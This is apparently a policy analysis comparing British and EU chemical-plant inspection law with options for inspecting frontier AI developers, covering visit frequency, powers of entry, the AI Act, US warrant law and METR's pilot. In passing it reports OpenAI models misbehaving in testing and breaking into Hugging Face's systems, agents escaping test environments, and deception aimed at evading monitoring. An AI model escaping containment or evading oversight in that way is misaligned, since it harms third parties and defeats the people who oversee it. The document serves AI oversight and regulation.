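British operators know a great deal about an inspection before it happens. HSE's guide on what to expect from inspectors describes a yearly cycle. By the end of January, operators with sites due for inspection receive a draft intervention plan with the topics, approximate timing and estimated hours. They can discuss the draft, and the final version follows by the end of March, with an outline of the following year. The plan "should not contain any surprises", according to the guide. Inspectors then agree the exact dates with each site.

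At the end of the visit, the inspectors discuss their findings with the operator. HSE aims to send its report within four weeks, though the law allows four months. The operator then has four weeks to reply with its proposals, and the authority has another four weeks to comment on them.

The advance notice makes sense because inspectors sample only a few critical controls and need the right engineers and records to be available on the day. The sample can be narrow, as reports from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on a site near Preston show. ONR released *COMAH inspection reports for Springfield Fuels Ltd* (2025) in response to a request for all such reports from the previous three years. It supplied three reports, one from May 2021 on ammonia, one from November 2021 on the condition of equipment for hydrogen fluoride, and one from November 2024. ONR also oversees nuclear safety, so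 inspectors may have visited in the three years between the last two reports, but it released no COMAH reports from that period.

Operators pay for the inspectors' time, including preparation and report-writing, so they pay less for a site that needs less attention. HSE raised the COMAH rate from £212 to £218 an hour on 1 April 2026 (HSE, 2026).

Otherwise the British system changed little in 2025 and 2026. HSE's web page *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015*, dated December 2025, still describes a yearly inspection plan for each site, which the authority makes available to the operator. The public can ask for details of inspections but does not receive the plan automatically.

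### How often inspectors come in practice

European Union countries report their inspection figures to the European Commission every few years. The figures below come from Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), which the Commission paid for, and from two of the Commission's own reports, one from 2021 and the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

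| Period | Sites at end of period | Upper-tier sites visited yearly | Lower-tier sites visited within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 11,297 | 58% | 77% |
| 2015–2018 | 11,776 | 70% | 92% |
| 2019–2022 | 11,059 | 65% | 86% |

The number of sites fell after 2018 only because Britain left the European Union. The 27 remaining members had 10,836 sites in 2018, and their total rose slightly after that. Several countries blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for less frequent inspections in the latest period.

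The lower-tier column needs more caution, because two Commission reports give different figures for the same period. The 2021 report counts 6,140 of 6,686 lower-tier sites (92 per cent) as inspected every three years, while the 2025 report gives 65 per cent. Britain's departure from the EU cannot explain the difference, because Britain had only 8 per cent of the sites. The 2025 report describes the latest figure, 86 per cent, as a large improvement, but if the 2021 count is right, coverage fell. The upward trend is clearer over a longer period, since inspectors reached only 42 per cent of lower-tier sites in 2009–2011, when European law set no minimum frequency for them.

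A country can also legally visit well under 100 per cent of its upper-tier sites in a year. In 2012–2014 ten countries, including Germany and Britain, used a systematic appraisal, so they did not have to visit every upper-tier site each year. Amec Foster Wheeler calculated that the remaining countries visited 79 per cent of these sites each year, so about a fifth of the sites that should have had a yearly visit did not get one. The share of sites visited each year fell in Germany and Finland when they adopted an appraisal. Germany has about a third of all the sites, so its choice strongly affects the European average.

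Countries applying the same directive inspected sites at very different rates. Eight countries, among them Poland and the Czech Republic, inspected every upper-tier site every year in 2012–2014. Italy inspected only 20 per cent of its upper-tier sites at all in those three years. It cited organisational and financial constraints, and later changed its law so that operators would pay for inspections. Ireland, which inspected over 90 per cent each year, also mentioned a lack of staff and money. Inspectors visited over 90 per cent of lower-tier sites in Britain and France but 12 per cent in Greece.

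Even the countries with an appraisal went a long time without inspecting some sites. Germany inspected 86 per cent of its upper-tier sites at least once in the three years, and Portugal inspected 68 per cent. Amec Foster Wheeler accepted that this could be lawful but suggested checking that no upper-tier site goes too long without an inspection.

Recent British figures show whether inspectors keep to their plans, but not how often they visit. HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) reports that there are over 1,600 major-hazard installations and that HSE met its target of completing 90 per cent of major-hazard interventions on time. An authority could meet that target while planning very few visits. For 2025/26, HSE (2026) reports 14,927 proactive workplace inspections, but it plans its major-hazard inspections separately and gives no total for them. It also reports that assessors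 finished 158 of 186 safety assessments on time across COMAH sites, offshore operations and gas operations combined.

European figures should improve from 2027, when countries will first use a simpler reporting format that concentrates on standardised numbers. The Commission adopted the format in January 2025, and the first reports will cover 2023 to 2026. The Commission's 2025 report proposes no change to the intervals between visits.

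### Yearly visits to an AI developer

A refinery changes little from year to year, so an inspector who visits annually can still know it well. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted four models released by Google DeepMind in seven weeks in autumn 2026. If Google DeepMind kept up that pace, it would release about 30 a year, and an annual inspector would see nearly all of them only in the records. Models the company never releases would add to the number.

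The deadlines for reporting findings are also too long for AI development. In the four months that the directive allows for written conclusions, a developer working at that pace would release about ten models. HSE's quicker exchange of letters takes up to 12 weeks, enough time to release about seven. An inspector at an AI developer would have to deliver urgent findings before leaving the site and the rest within a week or two.

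Yearly visits would still suit things that change more slowly than a company's models, such as its management. An inspector could trace how managers decided what a research agent may do, read a year's incident reports and check whether the company had completed the actions it agreed to the year before. With a fixed date, inspectors also visit companies that have reported no incidents all year, whether because none occurred or because nobody was checking for them.

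A yearly visit catches a problem in time only by luck. If inspectors had visited OpenAI in April 2026, they would have left before a team there noticed its models misbehaving in late May. Their next visit would have come nine months after the models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Agreeing the date of a visit in advance is riskier at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. A plant's operator cannot redesign its pipework in the week before a visit, but a developer can withdraw an agent's permissions in an afternoon and restore them after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could guard against this by reading the whole year's logs and giving less weight to the settings on the day, provided the company could not edit the logs.

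A ranking by hazard would matter less for AI than for chemicals. HSE has to divide its time among 1,600 installations, but so few companies work at the frontier that an authority could visit all of them every year. It could still use a ranking to decide how long to stay at each one and which teams to see.

Britain's lighter treatment of good performers would be dangerous to copy unchanged. A chlorine plant with a good record will probably use the same tanks next year, but a developer's good record concerns models it has already replaced. A company that monitors its agents badly may also have a clean record because it missed incidents. An authority could reasonably give less attention to a developer that looks hard for incidents and reports what it finds, but should restore that attention when the developer's models become much more capable.

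Priority topics look more promising. In one year, the authority might examine the permissions of research agents at every developer, using a guide it had already published. The companies would prepare for the inspection, which is partly the aim, and the scores would show which precautions were practical. Since AI has few agreed standards of good practice, the guide might become one of the first. British regulators spent two years preparing climate change as a topic, but the authority could not take that long.

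### Visits triggered by events

Chemical law already links some visits to events and requires operators to give notice of significant changes. An AI law could extend this to changes inside an AI company.

| Event | What a visit could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Weak plans and safeguards, before the model exists | Gains from cheaper runs or from better tools around an old model |
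| A new internal model | Poor controls when staff first rely on it | Gradual updates that nobody calls a new model |
| A jump in agent use | Growing dependence on agents without any new model | One small, dangerous change in what an agent may do |
| An incident | Failures that nobody had predicted | Failures that staff do not notice or do not understand |

Most of these events need careful definition. A training run could count as large relative to the developer's biggest run so far, since a fixed threshold would soon go out of date. For a new internal model, the event could be its first use by staff for real work. To cover gradual updates, the law could also require notice whenever a model's score on an agreed set of tests has risen by a certain amount since the last inspection.

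The authority might ask the company to report when the peak computing power its research agents use has doubled since the last visit. Giving agents a dangerous new permission, such as permission to change the company's monitoring software, should count as a reportable event by itself.

Incidents raise a different problem, because they come to light only if someone recognises them. OpenAI's leaders failed to do so in early July, and a rule requiring notice of "serious" incidents would have depended on the same judgement. It would be safer to require notice whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, even if it does no damage. Article 20 already treats near misses as grounds for an inspection.

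If every event led to a visit, inspectors would go to a developer like Google DeepMind more than twice a month for new models alone. The law should therefore require developers to report every event on the list and let the authority decide which ones warrant a visit, though the authority would always investigate an escape from a test environment. Developers would have to report a training run some weeks before it starts, because a notice that arrives when the run is nearly over is of little use.

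The main weakness of basing visits on events that developers report is that the developer decides whether an event has happened. It could split one large training run into two smaller ones, or raise its agent use in steps just below the limit. If the authority relied on events alone, the developers with the most to hide would report the least. On a yearly visit, inspectors can compare a developer's notices with its computing records and ask about anything missing.

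### Continuous presence and its cost

Some inspectors could work on site at a developer all year, as they do at American nuclear plants. They would learn of changes that nobody had thought to report. At OpenAI, inspectors on site might have connected the warning signs from May and July before testing resumed, whereas an inspector who visited later could only have read about them.

Permanent inspectors would miss things too. A handful of people cannot follow what thousands of AI agents do overnight, so they would rely on automated monitoring, much of which the company itself would have built. They would also see more of the teams they sat with than of others, and over time they might come to share those teams' view of what is normal.

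HSE's hourly rate gives a rough idea of the relative costs. Suppose a visit takes three inspectors a week on site and another week to prepare and write up, or about 225 hours in all.

| Arrangement at one developer | Hours a year | Cost at £218 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly visit | 225 | about £49,000 |
| Ten visits after events | 2,250 | about £490,000 |
| A visit for each of 30 new models | 6,750 | about £1.5 million |
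| Four permanent inspectors | 6,400 | about £1.4 million |

AI specialists would probably cost more than £218 an hour, but a higher rate would raise every row in proportion. On these assumptions, a permanent team becomes cheaper than separate visits at about 28 visits a year, slightly below the rate at which Google DeepMind was releasing models. For a developer that releases models less often, visits after selected events would cost much less and probably catch most of the important changes.

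Cost is unlikely to decide whether inspectors visit yearly or stay on site permanently. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a permanent team with well under 1 per cent of that budget. Finding enough inspectors would be harder. Yearly visits to six developers would take less than one person's full-time work. A permanent team of four at each would need 24 specialists, and the developers would also like to hire those people.

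An authority with few specialists could begin with yearly visits and event notices from developers, then place its first permanent inspectors at the developers that send the most notices. Inspectors from outside the permanent team should still inspect those developers every year, because they would be more likely to question things the team no longer notices.

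## Powers to enter, examine and question, at plants and at AI labs

A British inspector can enter a chemical plant without the manager's permission or a court order. This right comes from section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which Parliament passed two months after the Flixborough explosion and which covers all kinds of workplaces. The British authorities treat COMAH as health and safety regulations under that Act, according to the policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*. Inspectors therefore have the same basic powers at major-hazard sites as at other workplaces.

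No official has an equivalent set of powers over an AI developer. European Union officials come closest. Since August 2026 they have been able to demand deep access to AI models and to enter some companies' offices, but the two powers come from different parts of the AI Act and differ in scope. Britain has nothing comparable for AI, and the US Constitution would limit any right of entry that Congress or a state created.

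### What section 20 allows

Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think a situation is or may be dangerous. They must have reason to believe entry is necessary to enforce safety law, but they do not have to suspect an offence. Section 20 does not require HSE to give notice, but its policy is to agree the dates of routine COMAH visits with operators.

Inspectors may bring other authorised people, such as a metallurgist, and any equipment they need. If they expect serious obstruction, they may also bring a police officer.

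Once inside, inspectors may examine, measure, photograph and record. They may order the operator to leave all or part of the site undisturbed for as long as they reasonably need to examine it. If the Act had been in force in March 1974, an inspector at Flixborough could have stopped the company from removing the cracked reactor, and so from fitting the bypass, until someone had found out why it cracked.

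Inspectors may take samples of anything on the site and of the air in and around it. If an article or substance appears to have caused danger, or likely to cause it, they may have it dismantled or tested, but may damage it only if necessary. They may also take it away and keep it to examine it, prevent tampering or preserve it as evidence.

Anyone likely to have relevant information must answer an inspector's questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. That person may nominate one other person to be present, and the inspector decides who else may stay. A plant manager therefore has no right to sit in while an inspector questions a technician.

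Inspectors may read and copy any document that safety law requires the company to keep, and any other they need for the investigation. People on the site must give whatever help is within their control, such as unlocking a room. The list of powers ends with "any other power which is necessary" for enforcing the law, so Parliament did not have to predict every tool an inspector might want.

HSE can also demand information without a visit. Section 27 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* allows it, with a minister's consent, to serve a notice requiring any person to provide specified information by a deadline. The notice can go to a supplier or contractor as well as the operator. An AI regulator with the same power could ask a cloud company how much computing power a developer had rented, and compare the answer with the training runs the developer had reported.

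### What protects the company and its staff

A person responsible for the premises may ask to be present when inspectors dismantle or test something. Inspectors must first consult suitable people about the dangers of the test, for example that a vessel may still contain gas. If they take a substance away, they must leave a notice describing it and, where practicable, give the company part of a sample to analyse itself.

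No court may use an employee's compelled answers as evidence against that employee, or against the employee's spouse or civil partner, in any proceedings. An engineer can therefore admit to approving an unsafe modification without that admission becoming evidence against them. The protection does not cover documents that inspectors find because of an answer, and it does not stop a prosecutor from using the answer against anyone else, including the company.

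Inspectors cannot compel anyone to produce documents covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. A company that commissions its accident investigations through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold some of the findings. AI developers could do the same with reports on escaped agents, so a law on AI inspection should require a factual record of each incident, made independently of any legal advice.

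AI companies would probably care most about protecting their trade secrets. Section 28 of the same Act forbids people to disclose what they learn through section 20, including trade secrets, except to perform their functions, for legal proceedings or official inquiries, or with consent. A later amendment lifts this ban for information that a body covered by the Freedom of Information Act, such as HSE, holds in its own right. A chemical company therefore now relies mainly on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, one of which covers trade secrets. An AI developer whose training methods are worth billions of dollars would want stronger protection than these exemptions.

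Section 28 also requires inspectors to tell workers the relevant facts about the premises, and any action the inspectors plan, when workers need this information to stay adequately informed about their safety. Inspectors must give the employer the same information. An AI law could adapt this rule so that an inspector who found a fault in one team's test environment would warn other teams that used it.

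### Newer powers over computers

COMAH is a joint system, and officers of the environmental regulators get their powers from section 108 of the *Environment Act 1995*. Most of these powers resemble those in section 20, and even the wording on samples and compelled answers is similar. The version for England and Wales differs from section 20 in three ways that matter for AI.

Section 108 allows officers to enter at any time in an emergency, by force if necessary. Otherwise, if the occupier refuses entry or seems likely to, and officers expect to need force, they must get a court warrant. Except in an emergency, they also need consent or a warrant to enter a home or bring in heavy equipment.

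It also lets officers require a company to produce any electronic information that is "accessible from the premises", in a readable form that they can take away, and operate the company's equipment to get it. They may also search the premises and seize documents. These powers normally require consent or a warrant. But officers may seize documents or extract data without either if they reasonably believe that the material is evidence of a breach and that they must act to prevent anyone from hiding, altering or destroying it.

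For an AI lab, this is a better model than section 20. The 1974 Act was written for physical objects and paper records kept on a site, and it is not obvious that a file of model weights is an "article" that inspectors can find "in" any premises. A developer's staff in London may work with a model stored in another country. A power over whatever they can access from their desks would cover the model wherever it is stored.

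Finally, officers may install monitoring equipment on a site and leave it there. At a factory this might be a gauge on an outfall pipe. At an AI company it could be a record of agents' actions that the authority controls and the company cannot edit. Inspectors who visited once a year would depend heavily on such a record.

### Access to models under the AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the European Union. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on its models and other information. Under Article 92, it can run its own evaluation of a model. The Office could only make requests until 2 August 2026, a year after the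 providers' own duties began, when it gained the power to enforce both articles.

Article 91 resembles HSE's power to demand information by notice. Article 92 corresponds to the power to sample and test, but it is harder to use. The European Commission's *Article 92*, in its consolidated text of July 2026, requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Office may then evaluate the model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. A British inspector can take a sample at the start of a routine visit without showing that the paperwork was inadequate.

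Once the AI Office has a ground for an evaluation, however, it can demand extensive access. Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through programming interfaces, which let other software send requests to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more. Its decision must specify the access required and a deadline, and the provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

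The new rules also let the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the evaluators' access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. British chemical law, by contrast, lets the operator ask to watch a test. Each rule suits its hazard, because a developer who sees an evaluator's questions could train the model to answer them well, while an operator's knowledge of the test does not change how chlorine behaves.

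Switching off logs is risky, though, because they are one of the main ways to notice that an agent has misbehaved or that an intruder has stolen a password. An evaluator with employee-level access to an unlogged system would also be an attractive target for a thief. It would be safer for the Commission to keep its own complete record and have the provider stop only the logs that reveal the test questions.

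Of the British powers, taking possession is the least suited to AI labs. An inspector who removes a faulty valve preserves the evidence and removes the danger, but an official who copies a model's weights leaves the original running, and somebody could steal the copy from the regulator. The European rules refer to access to weights, not to their removal, and require outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. In most cases, an order to preserve a particular version of the model, with inspectors examining it on the company's own computers, would achieve the same purpose with less risk.

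### A right of entry, but for AI systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) created a right to enter buildings by inserting a new Article 75a into the AI Act. Neither of the two articles above gives that right, nor do the July rules on evaluations. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office's new powers apply from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

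During an inspection under Article 75a, AI Office staff may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union
- examine books, data and other relevant material, however the company stores it
- take copies or extracts
- ask staff for spoken or written explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and retain data. If the company obstructs a visit, national authorities must help the Office, with the police if necessary. The article also gives the Office the general powers of European product inspectors, which include unannounced visits. Agence Europe, reporting on a draft, compared the inspection powers to those in competition law, under which Commission officials can visit a company's offices without warning to look for evidence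 of a cartel.

In some countries the AI Office will need a judge's authorisation to inspect. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask what grounds the Office has for suspicion. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

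On paper this comes close to section 20, but it has two large gaps. One is that most frontier developers have their headquarters and many of their researchers in the United States, so the AI Office could enter a company's office in Dublin but not the one in San Francisco where its researchers train the models. Remote inspections and orders for access may reach further, but a company could contest them.

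The other gap is legal. Article 75a of the AI Act covers AI systems, but the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models. A *model* is the trained program itself, while an *AI system* combines a model with an interface, tools and permissions so that people can use it. Article 75a covers systems that a company has built on its own model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure, so a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model would usually be covered. It also covers systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office enforces the systemic-risk duties for models under the articles that contain no right of entry.

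The division may matter less in practice than in law. The AI Office can use information from an Article 75a inspection for any purpose of the AI Act, so a worrying document found in Dublin could probably support a later demand under Article 91 or 92. But the AI Office could not lawfully enter a developer's premises solely to check how the developer manages a model's systemic risks.

### Whether the Act reaches internal models

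All these powers depend on the AI Act applying, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025) examines both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research. The Omnibus did not change the provisions in dispute.

Pistillo finds four ways the Act might apply. The first and probably best is that the Act covers providers who put an AI system "into service" in the Union, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. A developer that gave an internal agent to its staff in Paris would seem to fit. The second is that it covers systems that companies place on the market, which could include any supply for business use, even the supplier's own. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of "market". The third is that it covers "deployers"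 in the Union, meaning people or companies that use AI systems under their own authority. The fourth is that it covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that somebody uses in the Union. If an agent in California wrote research code and the company's European staff used that code, the Act could apply to the agent.

The case against starts with the Act covering AI systems that companies place on the market or put into service, but general-purpose models only when companies place them on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, the use is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and it does not affect people's rights.

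Pistillo replies that internal models rarely run on their own. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful research, and these make it part of an AI system. Recital 97 treats a company's model as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system that is on the market or in service. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the model inside that system also comes under the Act.

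Two exceptions in the Act could still exclude much of a lab's work. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, argues that research agents mostly do not fit the second exception, although they seem to at first, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. It draws on European chemicals law, which associates scientific research with controlled, laboratory-scale work. On that reading, a model built to simulate a fruit fly would be exempt, but an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model would not. Apollo Research accepts that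 the Commission could choose a broader definition of scientific research that also covered very large projects.

Pistillo's reading is more persuasive for systems, because the phrase about a provider's own use is in the Act's binding text and would have little purpose if internal use never counted. For models, the wording of Recital 97 favours developers less than they might hope, because the more a company relies on its agents to write code and test products, the harder it is to argue that the agents' work is not essential to what it sells.

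Even if Pistillo's side prevailed, there would be gaps. A company could let only staff outside Europe use its most powerful agent, and keep the agent's output outside Europe too. And if the Act covered an agent only as an AI system, few duties would apply, because the Act's heaviest duties on systems concern listed "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and border control, and writing AI research code is not a listed use. The duties that matter for a research agent are those on models with systemic risk.

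The exemption for testing is more troubling. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Article 2(8) would probably have excluded the main model from the Act at the time, unless OpenAI's staff were already using it for real work. Pistillo notes that the duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, including its development, but only to models that the Act covers, and OpenAI did not intend to release this one. COMAH has no equivalent exemption. The operator of a new establishment has duties before construction begins, and the authority's remit includes accidents during commissioning as well as production.

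### What British officials can do at a lab

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. The government set it up as a research body rather than a regulator, and it has no statutory power to test models, enter labs, demand documents or question staff. Companies give it access by agreement, can decide what it sees, and can stop cooperating without breaking any law.

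Other British officials have powers over AI labs, but for other purposes. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can require a company to let the Commissioner's staff enter its premises and examine how it handles personal data. Such an examination could cover the data used to train a model, but not whether an agent can escape its test environment.

Safety inspectors can already enter the London offices of Google DeepMind under section 20. They would normally come from the local council, which enforces safety law in ordinary offices instead of HSE, and they would check things like wiring or staircases. In principle they might do more, because the 1974 Act also requires employers to protect people other than their employees from health and safety risks arising from the way they run their business. If a company's AI agents could disable a hospital's computers, the company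 would arguably be creating such a risk, and section 20 would then let inspectors carry out examinations, copy documents and question people.

That would be a very ambitious use of a law from 1974, and a court might reject it. Councils would also need specialists they have had no reason to employ. But Britain would not have to invent the powers. Once Parliament had written safety duties for inspectors to enforce, it could apply section 20 to AI developers, as it did to COMAH sites.

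### Reports, audits and voluntary tests in the United States

American state laws rely on companies to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, quarterly unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. The law does not let officials enter a lab, question its staff or query a model.

SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI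 might not have had to report it under either of these criteria.

Two other parts of SB 53 make its reports more useful. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can enforce that ban if a summary turns out to be wrong. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but those employees have to decide to come forward, whereas a chemical inspector can question a technician in private.

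New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours but still relies on the company's own account. Illinois goes further and requires large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. Auditors can compare a company's statements with its internal records, as an inspector would, but they are not public officials and have no general power to seize evidence or compel an engineer to answer questions.

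At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements can give government testers more technical insight than a site visit would, but companies can refuse terms they dislike.

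The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer falsely told customers that it monitored all its agents, the commission could demand the records. The commission would have much less to investigate if a developer's agents were dangerous but its statements about them were accurate.

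### When an American inspector needs a warrant

A state or federal law could go beyond requiring reports and create a right of entry. Such a law would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes.

The leading case on safety inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An inspector from the federal workplace safety agency asked to look around the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. He told the owner, Bill Barlow, that nobody had complained about the firm and that the agency's selection process had picked it. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant. Federal law authorised such inspections without one, in terms similar to those of section 20, but the Supreme Court ruled five to three that this part of the law was unconstitutional.

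The Court made the warrant easy to get, however. The agency could get one by showing a judge that it had chosen Barlow's business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and the desired frequency of inspections. It did not need evidence that he had broken any rule. It could also apply without telling the company, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

A Seveso-style inspection programme would suit this requirement well. If an authority ranked AI developers by hazard and published an inspection schedule, it could show the judge why a particular company was due for inspection. A reported event, such as the start of a large training run, could be another neutral reason to inspect.

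The Court has accepted inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that they will have less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a junkyard in Brooklyn where Joseph Burger dismantled cars. He had neither the licence nor the records that state law required, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections in such an industry:

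- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it
- the inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work
- the law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

On the second condition, the Court stressed surprise, since stolen cars and parts pass through a junkyard quickly.

The Supreme Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck this down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they needed licences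 and had to follow tax and hygiene rules. The majority wrote that the Court had put only four industries in that category in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

### Could AI be a closely regulated industry?

One argument in favour is the danger of frontier AI development. The majority in *Patel* remarked that nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Frontier developers would find it hard to say the same of their work, because they publish documents about how their models might contribute to catastrophes.

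A new industry may still qualify for warrantless inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld such inspections for mines, the Court considered how long the government had regulated an industry. But it said this could not be the only test, because then a new and very dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could never qualify. Like Seveso, the mining law required regular inspections, at least four a year for every underground mine and two for every surface mine, so mine owners knew what to expect and inspectors had little freedom to single anyone out.

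Surprise is also more necessary for AI inspections than it was for hotel inspections. A developer can change an agent's permissions in minutes, which is less time than it takes to hide a stolen car.

The main argument against this is that American law barely regulates AI development at present. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and the state laws mostly require companies to publish their plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, heed an auditor. If a hotel's licence, tax and hygiene rules were not enough, a few recent disclosure laws probably would not be either. The harm from AI is also less well established than the harm from mining, where inspectors could point to a long history of deaths.

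A federal law could help bring frontier AI developers within the warrant exception for closely regulated industries by requiring them to hold a licence, follow detailed safety rules and accept regular inspections. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court counted the state's licensing and record-keeping rules for junkyards as evidence that the industry was closely regulated. Lower courts have applied the exception more broadly than the Supreme Court has, including to commercial trucking. But a legislature that relied on the exception would be taking a risk, since a company could refuse entry and spend years in court.

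AI development probably does not count as closely regulated under present law, so an inspection law should provide for warrants. This would add only a modest burden to ordinary visits. Most companies would probably let inspectors in without a warrant, as the Court expected most businesses to do after *Barlow's*, and a judge could quickly approve the remaining inspections if the authority had a neutral plan for choosing sites. For documents, the authority could use subpoenas, which a company may challenge before it faces a penalty. To prevent tampering in the meantime, the law could require companies to preserve logs and model versions as soon as they receive a demand.

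Permanent inspectors would be harder to authorise, because a warrant normally covers one inspection for a stated purpose. American nuclear inspectors work at plants whose owners accepted inspection as a condition of their federal licences. Without a licence for frontier AI, a permanent government team would need either the company's continuing consent or a court willing to extend the exception to the warrant requirement.

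The power to compel answers would also need adjusting in the United States. The Fifth Amendment lets individuals, though not companies, refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. The government can override a refusal by granting immunity, but under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) the immunity must cover both the answers and any evidence investigators find by using them. Section 20 protects only the answers. An American inspector who used the British power to question an engineer could therefore make it much harder to prosecute that engineer later, although the company could still be prosecuted.

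### The powers side by side

The table lists a British inspector's main powers at a chemical plant and the closest equivalents officials have at an AI lab. In the American and British columns, "voluntary" means the company can refuse.

| Power at a plant | AI lab in the EU | AI lab in the US | AI lab in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | AI Office may enter premises in the Union to inspect certain AI systems; some countries require a judge's approval | No right specific to AI; a new one would probably need warrants | No right specific to AI |
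| Bring experts and equipment | Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models | Voluntary testing by CAISI; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
| Order things left undisturbed | AI Office may seal premises and records, and order a company to retain data | No general power specific to AI | No power specific to AI |
| Take samples and run tests | Article 92 evaluations, with access to code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
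| Take dangerous items away | AI Office may copy data; no express power to remove a model | No power specific to AI | No power specific to AI |
| See and copy records | Article 91 requests for models; examination and copying during inspections of AI systems | Summaries and incident reports under state laws; federal demands for documents in consumer cases | Information Commissioner, for personal data only |
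| Require answers from staff | AI Office may ask for explanations during inspections of AI systems | Federal demands for testimony in consumer cases | No power specific to AI |

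## What outside evaluators have been able to see inside AI labs

No official has a right to inspect an AI developer's research agents, but some developers have invited outside researchers to examine them. The non-profit evaluator METR did much of this work in 2026. Its arrangements with the companies are the closest thing so far to a trial of on-site inspection at AI labs.

The main difference from a COMAH inspection, where a refinery manager who turned away an HSE inspector would be committing an offence, is that METR has no legal power. Like the government testers in Britain and the United States, it sees only what a company agrees to show it, and the company can withdraw that agreement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute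 for testing.

### A pilot with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) outlined a plan to periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR would assess the company as a whole instead of a single model, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on companies for similar reasons.

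Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm there. It published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

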